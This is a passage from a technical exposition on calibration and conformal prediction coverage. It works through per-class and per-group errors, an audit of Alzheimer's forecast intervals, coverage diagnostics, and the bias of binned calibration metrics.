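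The per-class results are still useful to a clinic because they show which patients the errors affect. After isotonic regression, AlexNet gave the wrong diagnosis for 64% of the recordings with AF. A doctor needs to know that, and good overall calibration would not reveal it. Kleinberg and colleagues take a similar view of COMPAS. They consider calibration within groups crucial, but say it may still be important to know that a tool treats the true positives or true negatives of two groups differently. For AF, the share of missed cases shows this more directly than an ECE does.

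### Lower class-wise errors but a higher ECE

Per-class and overall results can conflict even when samples are not sorted by true class. In *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) recalibrated a network that classifies viruses for gene therapy as empty, carrying single-stranded DNA or carrying double-stranded DNA. They used an extension of Platt scaling to several classes and a test set of 310 samples.

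| Error | Before | After | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise, empty | 0.023 | 0.030 | +28% |
| Class-wise, single-stranded | 0.042 | 0.027 | −37% |
| Class-wise, double-stranded | 0.045 | 0.037 | −17% |
| Overall ECE | 0.016 | 0.022 | +33% |

The class-wise error fell for two of the three classes, and so did the average of the three, but the overall ECE rose by a third. Das and colleagues attribute this to the binning. The class-wise error for single-stranded DNA bins all 310 samples by their predicted probability of that class, even when another class is more likely. The overall ECE bins them by only the highest of the three probabilities. A method can therefore improve many of the smaller probabilities without lowering the ECE. Nearly all of the increase in ECE came from samples with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, where average confidence was 55% but only 46% of the answers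 were correct.

The increase is also small in absolute terms. A change of 0.006 in the ECE corresponds to about two samples out of 310, so it could easily be due to chance.

The same table lists Brier scores for each class, but with samples grouped by *true* class. The score for single-stranded DNA improved by 26%, while those for the other two classes got worse. Any method that shifts probability towards single-stranded DNA tends to produce this pattern, even if the original probabilities were correct. The overall Brier score is better evidence that the recalibration helped, and it improved by only about 4%.

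### Coverage for each true class

Prediction sets are different. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe a system that gives doctors a set of possible diagnoses for each head scan. The set contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time, but only because it lists common and fairly harmless conditions. It never includes a brain haemorrhage. To rule this out, one can require *class-conditional coverage*. With $C(X)$ the prediction set and $1-\alpha$ the target, say 90%,

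$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

Standard conformal prediction does not guarantee the target coverage for each true class. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a target of 90%, Ding and colleagues measured an overall coverage of 89.8%. But the prediction sets included the correct label for only 50.8% of the water jug photographs, compared with 99.2% of the flamingo photographs.

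The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. Each held-out case gets a score that is high when the model assigns a low probability to its true class, such as 1 minus that probability. With 99 held-out photographs of water jugs, the threshold for water jugs is the 90th smallest of their scores. The set for a new photograph includes "water jug" if the photograph's score for that class is no higher than this threshold. The same rule applies to every other class, with its own threshold.

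The procedure tests every class, so nobody needs to know the true class in advance. If the new photograph shows a water jug, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 held-out scores, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. This holds no matter how common water jugs are among the new photographs, as long as the new water jugs resemble the held-out ones.

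A perfect forecaster can meet this requirement, although she cannot avoid gaps between probability and outcome within a true class. In the earlier example of patients with risks of 60% and 10%, she can reach a coverage target of 90% for both the sick and the healthy. High-risk patients make up 300 of the 350 sick, or 86%, so including "sick" in all their sets, and in the sets of a random 30% of low-risk patients, covers 90% of the sick. Low-risk patients make up 69% of the healthy, so including "healthy" in all their sets, and in the sets of a random 67.5% of high-risk patients, covers 90% of the healthy. However, almost half of all patients then get a set with both answers, which gives them no information.

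Exaggerating a forecast, such as giving 90% instead of 60%, changes the scores but not their order within each class, so the sets stay the same.

Class-conditional coverage guarantees how often sets include the true class among sick people and among healthy people, but not how often a particular set is right. In the example, 32.5% of the high-risk patients get a set that contains only "sick". Just 60% of these patients are sick, although coverage is 90% in both classes. A doctor still needs calibrated probabilities to know how likely a patient with a given set is to be sick.

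Separate thresholds also need enough held-out cases of each class. With a target of 90% and fewer than nine cases of a class, the procedure has to include that class in every set. With ten cases, the guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples, but a particular sample has an 11% chance of giving coverage below 80%. Ding and colleagues therefore group classes whose scores have similar distributions and set one threshold per group. On four image data sets with up to 1,000 classes, this usually gave better class-conditional coverage and set sizes than a single threshold or a separate one for each class. The strict guarantee then applies to each group, and to a single class only as far as its scores resemble those of the others in its group.

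## Do prediction intervals keep their promised coverage within groups?

Conformal prediction guarantees that its 90% intervals contain the true value for at least 90% of all patients on average. The guarantee does not cover specific groups, such as patients over 80 or carriers of a particular gene. A doctor knows a patient's age and genes before the outcome, so low coverage in such a group is a real local failure, unlike many of the gaps researchers see when they sort cases by true class.

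### Split conformal prediction step by step

The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts and train a model on the first.
2. Predict the $n$ cases in the second part and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage.
4. Give each new case an interval that extends by this amount on both sides of its prediction.

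Suppose the errors for nine held-out patients are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 20 mmHg, and the target coverage is 80%. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth smallest error is 14. A new patient with a predicted blood pressure of 120 gets an interval from 106 to 134.

This works by the same rank argument as class-specific thresholds. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, her error has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight of all ten, whatever the model or the distribution of the errors. For a target of 90%, the interval extends by 20 mmHg, the largest of the nine errors. For 95%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval must be infinitely wide.

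The 80% is an average over all possible new patients and all possible held-out samples. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) showed that coverage varies little from one held-out sample to another when the samples are large. With 999 held-out cases and a target of 95%, his formula gives about an 8% chance that coverage will be below 94%.

More data does not correct uneven coverage across groups of patients. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for the 80% of patients who are under 70, and 15 mmHg for the rest. An interval of plus or minus 12 mmHg then covers 98% of the younger patients, 58% of the older ones and 90% of all patients. A larger held-out set would give a more precise estimate of the 12 mmHg needed for 90% coverage overall, but the older patients' coverage would stay near 58%.

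Vovk found a milder case in a collection of 4,601 emails, each either spam or not. With a target error rate of 5%, the prediction sets missed the right answer for 5.75% of test emails, averaged over eight random splits of the data. The rate was 6.7% for emails with few dollar signs and 2.9% for emails with more.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

The ideal would be conditional coverage for each single input $x$:

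$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the interval or set for input $X$. Vovk, building on Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population. If the inputs are continuous, so that no exact input has a positive probability, the intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input. For classification, the set must include each class with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With 1,000 classes and a target of 90%, the average set would therefore contain at least 900 of them.

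The proof compares two populations that are nearly impossible to distinguish from the training data. Suppose a method trained on 1,000 patients gives a finite interval to some kind of patient who makes up one in 100,000 of the population. There is a 99% chance that the training data include no such patient. The second population is identical, except that these rare patients' outcomes are spread evenly over an enormous range. Training data from the two populations would nearly always look the same, so the method would usually give the rare patients the same finite interval in both. In the second population that interval would almost always miss, which breaks the guarantee. With continuous inputs there is always a kind of patient rare enough for this argument.

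The second population is absurd, but a guarantee without assumptions must hold for it too. Assumptions can remove the problem. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has the right coverage at every input if the relationship is linear and the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. If those conditions fail, the interval may not have the right coverage.

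In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone a 99.5% interval. These intervals miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall in one group with a tenth of the population, they affect at most 5% of that group.

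Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do essentially better than this. 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals if the errors follow a bell curve, and 77% wider if they follow the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The requirement widens intervals this much because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

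If the groups are chosen in advance, it is easy to guarantee coverage in each one: steps 2 to 4 are run separately for each group, so that each gets its own error threshold. Researchers call this *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and the rank argument applies within each group as it did for the whole population. In the blood pressure example, the 90% intervals become about plus or minus 8 mmHg for younger patients and 25 for older ones. Coverage becomes 90% in both groups, and the average width barely changes.

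Separate calibration divides the held-out data, so each threshold rests on fewer cases. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100.

Groups can also overlap, since a patient may be both over 70 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues handle this by finding the threshold that each sufficiently large group needs and using the largest one among the patient's groups. The list of groups may be infinite, such as all spheres of similar patients, as long as it is simple enough relative to the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure its complexity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way, which is $d+1$ for spheres in a space of $d$ features. The intervals are close to the best possible of this type when there are few features and many patients, but no method beats the crude solution when there are more than about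 twice as many features as patients.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another compromise, which uses weights instead of groups. It requires

$$E\bigl[h(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr] = 0$$

for chosen functions $h$, where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if not. If $h$ is 1 for diabetics and 0 for everyone else, this is exact coverage among diabetics. A function that rises smoothly with age rules out coverage errors that follow that trend. Requiring the equation for every function would bring back full conditional coverage.

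Lei and Wasserman divide the space of inputs into small cells and guarantee coverage within each one. As the data grow, the cells can shrink, and if the outcomes also change smoothly with the inputs, coverage approaches the target at every input. This second result holds only in the limit of ever-larger data sets, so it does not guarantee the target coverage at each input for any particular data set.

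### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined coverage within groups of patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They used two models to forecast biological markers and cognitive test scores 12, 24 and 48 months after a single visit. One is a latent ODE, which treats the disease as a continuous process, and the other is a normalising flow, which learns the joint distribution of all the markers. The data came from two cohorts, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658 people). A visit counted as covered only if every marker measured at that visit fell inside its prediction interval.

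The researchers chose nine attributes, including age, sex, education, dementia severity and the number of copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. For every attribute except sex, they named the group at highest risk before looking at coverage. For sex, where neither group was clearly at higher risk, they used men. OASIS-3 lacked one attribute, which left 17 pairs of cohort and attribute. Each pair was tested with two models and two coverage targets, 90% and 95%, for a total of 68 combinations.

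Overall coverage met its target, but in 57 of the 68 combinations (84%), coverage in the high-risk group fell more than one percentage point short. Pooled intervals, which use one threshold for everybody, fell short for 44% of the high-risk groups, and separately calibrated intervals fell short for 71%. These results don't support the abstract's claim that all 57 failures came from pooled intervals. The count seems to include every combination in which at least one of these two standard methods failed.

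The 44% for pooled intervals also includes failures due to chance. If a group has 45 independent test visits and a true coverage of exactly 90%, its measured coverage will be more than one point too low 47% of the time. Several of the groups are about this small, so the 44% is weak evidence by itself.

With pooled intervals, coverage in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity averaged 6.1 percentage points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). These groups share many patients, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. The shortfall also varied with the model and the cohort, averaging only about two points for the normalising flow in ADNI.

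Coverage did not fall short on average across groups defined by age, sex, education or race, but it was about 5 percentage points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education.

### Small groups and heavy tails

The two standard methods fail for different reasons. Separate calibration fails when a group has too few held-out patients. By the rank argument, an interval based on the $k$-th smallest of $n$ errors has a coverage of

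$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Since $k$ cannot exceed $n$, coverage is at most 90% with nine patients and 75% with three. A 95% target needs at least 19 patients. With fewer, the strict procedure avoids under-coverage by making the interval infinitely wide, but Zhong and colleagues considered that useless to a doctor and used the largest available error instead. The conformal guarantee no longer applies after this change, so the failures of separate calibration in their audit don't contradict it. Across 1,346 small calibration sets for the normalising flow in ADNI, measured coverage at the 95% target differed from the formula by 0.2 percentage points on average.

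Pooled intervals fail when a group has heavier *tails*, meaning that large errors are more common in it than in the whole population. The older patients in the blood pressure example have this problem, and more data cannot fix it. The size of the group does set a limit. If pooled intervals miss a share $\alpha$ of all patients and a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, its miss rate is at most $\alpha/\pi$. The shortfall in its coverage is therefore at most

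$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

When intervals meet a 90% target overall, coverage can fall short by at most 2.5 points in a group with 80% of the patients, but by up to 40 points in a group with 20%. In the audit, groups with heavier tails relative to the population's tended to have lower coverage with pooled intervals (a correlation of −0.83 over 90 larger groups).

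These results are for the normalising flow at a 90% coverage target. The last two columns describe a correction that Zhong and colleagues propose, including the width of its intervals relative to a single pooled interval for everyone.

| High-risk group | Test visits | Pooled | Separate | Repaired | Width after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two APOE4 copies (ADNI) | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 1.6 |
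| Severe dementia score (ADNI) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 2.1 |
| Non-white (ADNI) | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 1.0 |
| At most 12 years of education (OASIS-3) | 226 | 85.8% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 1.1 |
| Men (OASIS-3) | 695 | 87.6% | 91.5% | 90.2% | 1.1 |

Separate calibration is the more local method, but it gave much worse coverage for people with two APOE4 copies. Each ADNI calibration set had only about 73 people, few of whom had two copies, and the researchers calibrated each forecast horizon separately. OASIS-3 had enough data on men for separate calibration to correct the low coverage of the pooled intervals.

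The target also affects which method does better. Rarity is a bigger problem at 95%, because a higher target needs more patients, while heavy tails are a bigger problem at 90%, where the pooled interval is narrower. For people with two APOE4 copies in ADNI, raising the target to 95% increased the pooled interval's coverage to 95.6%, but the separate interval's coverage reached only 57.8%.

### The repair and its cost

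Zhong and colleagues combine three steps:

- **Separate thresholds.** Each group gets its own threshold, which widens the intervals of groups with heavy tails.
- **More calibration data.** The researchers divide the patients into ten parts and calculate each patient's errors with a model that was not trained on that patient. To calibrate the intervals for one part, they use the errors from the other nine. This raises the typical number of visits per group and forecast horizon from about 17 to 78.
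- **A minimum width.** No group gets a lower threshold than the pooled one, which protects groups that are still too small.

The first two steps depend on each other. For people in ADNI with severe dementia scores, separate calibration alone gave 72.5% coverage at a 95% target, and adding the extra data raised it to 95.0%. For APOE4 carriers, extra data without separate calibration lowered coverage from 88.9% to 86.2% at a 90% target.

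The repaired intervals met the target for 91% of the high-risk groups. Their median width was 1.2 times the reference width, compared with 1.1 for the standard pooled intervals and 0.95 for the separate ones. The extra width is concentrated in the groups that are hardest to predict, and the intervals reach 2.1 times the reference width for severe dementia scores in ADNI. An interval that wide may contain the true value and still be of little help to a doctor.

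Because the repair reuses patients in this way, it guarantees overall coverage of only about $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a target of 90%, although measured coverage stayed much closer to 90%. The minimum width prevents intervals from being too narrow but not from being too wide. Non-white patients in ADNI, for example, still had 95.1% coverage. The repair also cannot fully compensate for scarce data. The calibration data contained only about 12 visits from APOE4 carriers with severe dementia scores. Coverage for this group rose from 64% to 86%, still below the 90% target, with intervals 2.2 times as wide.

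A method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which uses the weighted condition above, achieved almost the same coverage as the repair, but its intervals for the clinical-risk groups were wider. With the normalising flow at a 95% target, for instance, they were 1.68 times the reference width, compared with 1.42 times for the repair. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting to the groups, and the choice between these two methods mainly affects the width.

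### Finding coverage failures without a list of groups

An audit like this one can miss a failure in a group that nobody thought to check. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) turn the search for such failures into a prediction problem. They label each test case 1 if its interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not, and train a classifier to predict this label from the inputs. If coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, the best possible prediction is 0.9 for every case. If the classifier achieves a better proper score than this constant, coverage must be higher or lower than 90% for some cases.

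The improvement is the *excess risk of the target coverage*, or ERT. With $p(x)$ the true coverage at input $x$ and the Brier score as the proper score, the best possible classifier gives

$$\mathrm{ERT} = E\bigl[(p(X) - (1-\alpha))^2\bigr].$$

In the blood pressure example, always predicting 0.9 gives a Brier score of about 0.090. A classifier that predicts 0.98 for younger patients and 0.58 for older ones scores about 0.064, so the ERT is 0.026.

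Braun and colleagues recommend an easier-to-interpret version, the $L_1$-ERT, which estimates the average absolute gap between local coverage and the target. The classifier only has to predict whether coverage at each input is above or below the target, and one then measures how far actual coverage deviates in that direction. Here this gives 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.128, or about 13 percentage points. One can also calculate the contributions of over-coverage and under-coverage separately.

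The researchers always evaluate the classifier on cases it was not trained on, to prevent it from memorising noise. An imperfect classifier can then only make the estimate too low, apart from sampling error. A clearly positive value is evidence of a failure, but a value near zero may mean that the classifier was too weak to find one. A positive value can also come from an error in overall coverage. When the researchers tested intervals with 90% coverage everywhere against a target of 80%, the $L_1$-ERT was about 0.10, all of it due to over-coverage.

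Older measures compare coverage across groups. The *coverage gap*, or CovGap, is the average absolute gap between each group's coverage and the target, where the groups are usually clusters of inputs. *Worst-slab coverage* is the lowest coverage found among many slices of the input space, counting only slices that contain enough cases.

Braun and colleagues compared these measures on artificial data with eight input features, only one of which affected the size of the errors. They tested two sets of 90% intervals on 1,500 cases. The first had a constant width, and its local coverage differed from the target by 9.8 percentage points on average. The second had exactly the right coverage at every input.

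| Measure | Ideal value | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$-ERT | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| CovGap | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |

CovGap barely distinguished the perfect intervals from the faulty ones, because clusters based on all eight features mix cases with large and small errors. Worst-slab coverage made even the perfect intervals look bad, because a search through many slices will find one where coverage is low by chance. Only the $L_1$-ERT gave roughly the right answer for both. Another measure, which groups cases by the width of their intervals, could not detect the problem because the faulty intervals all had the same width.

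The data suited the new measure, since a good classifier can easily learn to ignore seven irrelevant features. But the advantage also appeared on eight real data sets. The researchers expressed each estimate as a percentage of the largest $L_1$-ERT that any classifier found on the same data. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, reached 69% on average, while dividing the inputs into clusters reached 34%. The true deviation is unknown for real data, so these percentages show only which classifiers find more of it.

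### Which conformal methods have the best local coverage?

Braun and colleagues used the ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 data sets, with a target coverage of 90%. Six of the data sets have a single numerical outcome and the rest have several. The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over the six single-outcome data sets. The deviation is the $L_1$-ERT in percentage points.

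| Method | How it adapts to the input | Average deviation | Width relative to constant-width intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | It does not | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | Predicts both ends of the interval, then moves them by a fixed amount | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| DR-CP | Keeps all values whose predicted probability density is above a threshold | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| C-PCP | Builds the interval around values sampled from the predicted distribution and adjusts it for each input | 3.7 | 1.29 |
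| Standardised residuals | Divides each error by its predicted standard deviation before setting the threshold | 2.8 | 0.99 |

All five methods guarantee the same marginal coverage, but their local deviations differ by more than a factor of two. Conformalised quantile regression improved only modestly on constant-width intervals. It adjusts every interval by the same fixed amount, as Bench and colleagues did for blood pressure, and this can correct only the average width.

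Braun and colleagues conclude that better local coverage often requires larger prediction sets. On the data sets with several outcomes, C-PCP had some of the best local coverage but also some of the largest sets, while a method designed to minimise size had smaller sets and worse local coverage. With a single outcome, however, standardised residuals reduced the deviation by about 60% without widening the intervals on average, because they narrowed the intervals for easy cases and widened them for hard ones. They had the lowest deviation on only three of the six data sets, so the best method depends on the data.

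Other methods localise the calibration itself by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one. This weighting does not automatically preserve the coverage guarantee. *ConformaDecompose* gradually reduces the weight of dissimilar cases and keeps a change only if it narrows the interval. It is meant to explain why an interval is wide, and it offers no coverage guarantee for the narrower intervals.

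Even with the ERT, the ranking of methods can depend on the choice of score. Braun and colleagues compared two ways to build prediction sets for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. One includes every class whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The other adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability is high enough. The threshold method had the lower $L_1$-ERT (0.007 against 0.041), but the cumulative method had the lower ERT when it was based on the negative log-likelihood (0.191 against 0.409). They attribute this to empty sets, which the threshold method produced more often. An empty set has a coverage of zero, and the logarithmic score penalises such low coverage much more heavily than the $L_1$-ERT does.

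## How finely can reliability be measured?

Calibration errors make even a perfect model look miscalibrated, just as worst-slab coverage made perfect intervals look faulty. The problem gets worse with finer groups because each holds fewer cases.

### The gap that chance produces

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in $n$ answers, and each answer really does have an 80% chance of being right. The share of correct answers will rarely be exactly 80%. It roughly follows a bell curve around $p = 0.8$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is

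$$E\,|\text{gap}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

The table shows what happens when 1,500 such answers are split into equal groups.

| Number of groups | Answers per group | Expected gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.064 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.32 |

Splitting each group into four doubles the apparent error. Suppose a model has 0.8 confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. With one answer per group, the gap is 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, so the average gap is 0.32 even though the model's confidence is exactly right.

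Splitting bins cannot lower the ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence that cancelled within one bin may now count separately. For example, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a "proximity-informed" ECE, which separates cases in dense and sparse regions of the data and is always at least as large as the ordinary ECE. An increase after splitting may come from real local errors, noise or both.

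Noise also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose a hospital tests a perfectly calibrated model on 10,000 patients from a majority group and 400 from a minority, with ten equally full bins for each. At an accuracy of 80%, the expected ECE is 0.01 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority. The expected gap also depends on how difficult the cases are. In a bin of 100 cases, it is 0.04 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.008 at 99%.

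The formula assumes independent cases. If many recordings come from the same few people, as in the pulse-signal study by Bench and colleagues, chance can produce much larger gaps than the formula gives for that number of recordings.

### Bins that are too fine or too coarse

An ECE cannot be negative, so for a perfectly calibrated model every chance deviation pushes it up. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that this upward bias is larger for better-calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports that the overestimate can differ between models, so it can change their ranking.

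Coarse bins have the opposite effect because over- and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel. With a fixed number of bins, adding test data removes the noise but not this cancellation. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that the ECE then approaches a value at or below the true error. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) warns that using a few bins with a lot of data can make a model look safer than it is.

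The best number of bins therefore depends on the test set size, $n$. In *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) derive a rule of thumb for a corrected version of the squared error. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the number of bins should grow as $n^{2/5}$, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.5 times as many bins.

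### Why the ENCE depends on the number of bins

The ENCE, which compares stated standard deviations with actual errors, has the same upward bias. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, simulated 5,000 errors from a bell curve and stated their standard deviation correctly. The ENCE should have been zero, but it was about 5% with 36 bins and grew with the square root of the number of bins.

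This can be checked by hand. With $M$ predictions in $N$ equal bins, the root-mean-square error of a bin has a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N/(2M)}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ gives

$$\mathrm{ENCE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M}},$$

which is 0.048 for 36 bins and 5,000 predictions. Even with 1,000 cases, the upper end of the minimum that Wibbeke and colleagues recommend, a perfect model would have an ENCE of about 0.07 with 15 bins.

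The ENCE of a badly calibrated model depends much less on the number of bins than that of a well-calibrated one. If every stated uncertainty is far too small, the gaps in all bins have the same sign, and the noise mostly cancels in their average. For a well-calibrated model, the gaps scatter around zero, and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling. Pernot concludes that researchers should compare ENCE values only if they were computed with the same bins. Even then, the value after a successful recalibration may mostly measure noise.

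His remedy is to compute the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot it against $\sqrt{N}$, fit a line and extend it to $N = 0$. If the model is calibrated, the 95% confidence interval for this intercept should include zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression and its impact on calibration* (2023) advises keeping at least 30 points in each bin and leaving the smallest numbers of bins out of the fit.

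For the atomisation energies from earlier sections, the fitted line gives an ENCE of about 0.045 at 16 bins. More than half of that, 0.026, comes from the term that grows with the number of bins. The remaining 0.019 is the intercept, a small error but clearly above zero.

Judging individual bins takes more data. Pernot tests whether the mean of $Z^2$ in a bin is compatible with 1 using the *bootstrap*, which redraws cases from the bin many times and records how much the mean varies. He recommends at least 100 points per bin, which gives nominal 95% intervals an actual coverage of at least 90%. If the z-scores have heavy tails, reaching 95% can take 1,000 points per bin. The atomisation energies would fill 138 bins of 100 but only 13 bins of 1,000. He suggests repeating the analysis with several bin sizes when the right size is in doubt.

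### Corrected estimates and confidence intervals

Another remedy is to estimate the part of the error due to chance and subtract it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes how the correction from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* works. For each bin, the correction treats the observed accuracy as the true one, simulates new accuracies around it and computes their average gap from the confidence. The estimated bias is the amount by which this average exceeds the observed gap.

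Suppose a bin has 100 cases with 80% confidence, and 84% of the answers are correct. The observed gap is 0.040 and the average simulated gap is 0.045. Subtracting the difference of 0.005 from the observed gap gives a corrected gap of 0.035. If exactly 80% of the answers are correct, the observed gap is zero and the corrected gap is −0.032. A true gap cannot be negative, but negative estimates offset overestimates in other bins.

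The correction is cleaner for squared gaps. Let $r_i$ be the outcome of case $i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its confidence. The squared gap of a bin with $n$ cases is

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\Bigr)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} r_i r_j\Bigr).$$

For a perfect model, the products $r_i r_j$ from different cases average to zero, but the squares $r_i^2$ are always positive and cause the bias. Sun and colleagues therefore drop the squares and divide the remaining sum by $n(n-1)$.

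They also found that bootstrap intervals for the overall calibration error miss the true value too often, especially for nearly calibrated models. This is probably because the bootstrap treats chance deviations in the test set as real and adds new noise to them. The problem is smaller for Pernot's mean of $Z^2$, where deviations in opposite directions can cancel. The estimate of the overall error behaves differently when the true error is zero, and Sun and colleagues derive intervals that account for this. An interval that includes zero is consistent with the model being calibrated but doesn't prove it.

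Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use held-out cases instead, much as the ERT does for coverage. They fit a recalibration function $g$ on one part of the test set and use it on the rest only to decide whether each stated probability $f$ is too high or too low. With $Y$ the outcome, their estimate for two classes is the average of

$$\operatorname{sign}(g - f)\,(Y - f).$$

Suppose $g$ suggests that a stated probability of 0.8 is too high. If the event doesn't happen, the case adds 0.8 to the estimate, and if it does, the case subtracts 0.2. For a perfect model these contributions average to zero, because the event happens 80% of the time. If $g$ gets the direction wrong for a miscalibrated model, the estimate falls. So on average, the estimate never exceeds the true error.

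To test this, the researchers took predictions from 176 yes-or-no classifiers. They fitted a separate model to the real outcomes and drew new outcomes from its probabilities, so the true probabilities were known. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases gave estimates that were too high in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the held-out estimator.

However, held-out estimates tend to be too low. In the median case, the default version captured 84% of the true error with two classes and 72% with three or more. With two classes, an ordinary ECE with bins holding equal numbers of predictions was about as accurate, so the main benefit there is a cautious estimate that noise does not inflate. With more classes, the new estimator was clearly more accurate than the alternatives.

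### Comparison with a simulated perfect model

One can also leave the ECE uncorrected and compare it with what a perfectly calibrated model would score by chance. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* does this with a method it calls *consistency resampling*, which repeatedly redraws predictions from the test set, simulates outcomes as if every stated probability were correct, and computes the ECE. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, perfect calibration is implausible.

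Suppose model A has an ECE of 0.02 on 10,000 cases and model B has an ECE of 0.05 on 500. With ten equally full bins and accuracy near 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.01 on A's test set and 0.045 on B's. The evidence of miscalibration is therefore strong for A and almost absent for B, even though B's ECE is higher. This doesn't show that B is better calibrated, because its test set is too small to reveal an error like A's.

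Such a test is still necessary after a correction. *T-Cal* (2022) compared corrected errors with the results of a formal calibration test for ImageNet classifiers and found no clear relation between them. A useful report gives both the size of an error and the strength of the evidence for it, because these are different quantities.

### Testing for a badly calibrated subgroup

Because the measured accuracy of each group is noisy, checking more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested at the 5% level on 20 separate groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 100 groups of 100 cases each, and confidence and true accuracy both at 80%, the largest gap between confidence and measured accuracy will typically be about 11 percentage points.

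Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, developed a test that accounts for the search for miscalibrated groups. It can check, for example, whether there is any kind of patient whose true risk exceeds the stated risk by more than 5 percentage points.

1. On one part of the data, train several models to predict the residual, the outcome minus the stated risk, from the inputs.
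2. Sort the remaining patients by their predicted residual, from largest to smallest.
3. Go down the list and add up the outcomes minus the stated risks minus 0.05, weighting each patient by the predicted residual. Record the highest total that any of the models reaches.
4. Simulate outcomes in which each patient's risk is exactly 5 points above the stated one and repeat step 3. Do this many times, and report a failure only if the real total is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

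If a subgroup's risk is much higher than stated and the models can identify that subgroup, its members come first, so the total rises quickly and then levels off or falls. Because step 4 repeats the whole search over models and cut-offs, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. Adding candidate models makes a real failure harder to detect, but the difficulty grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

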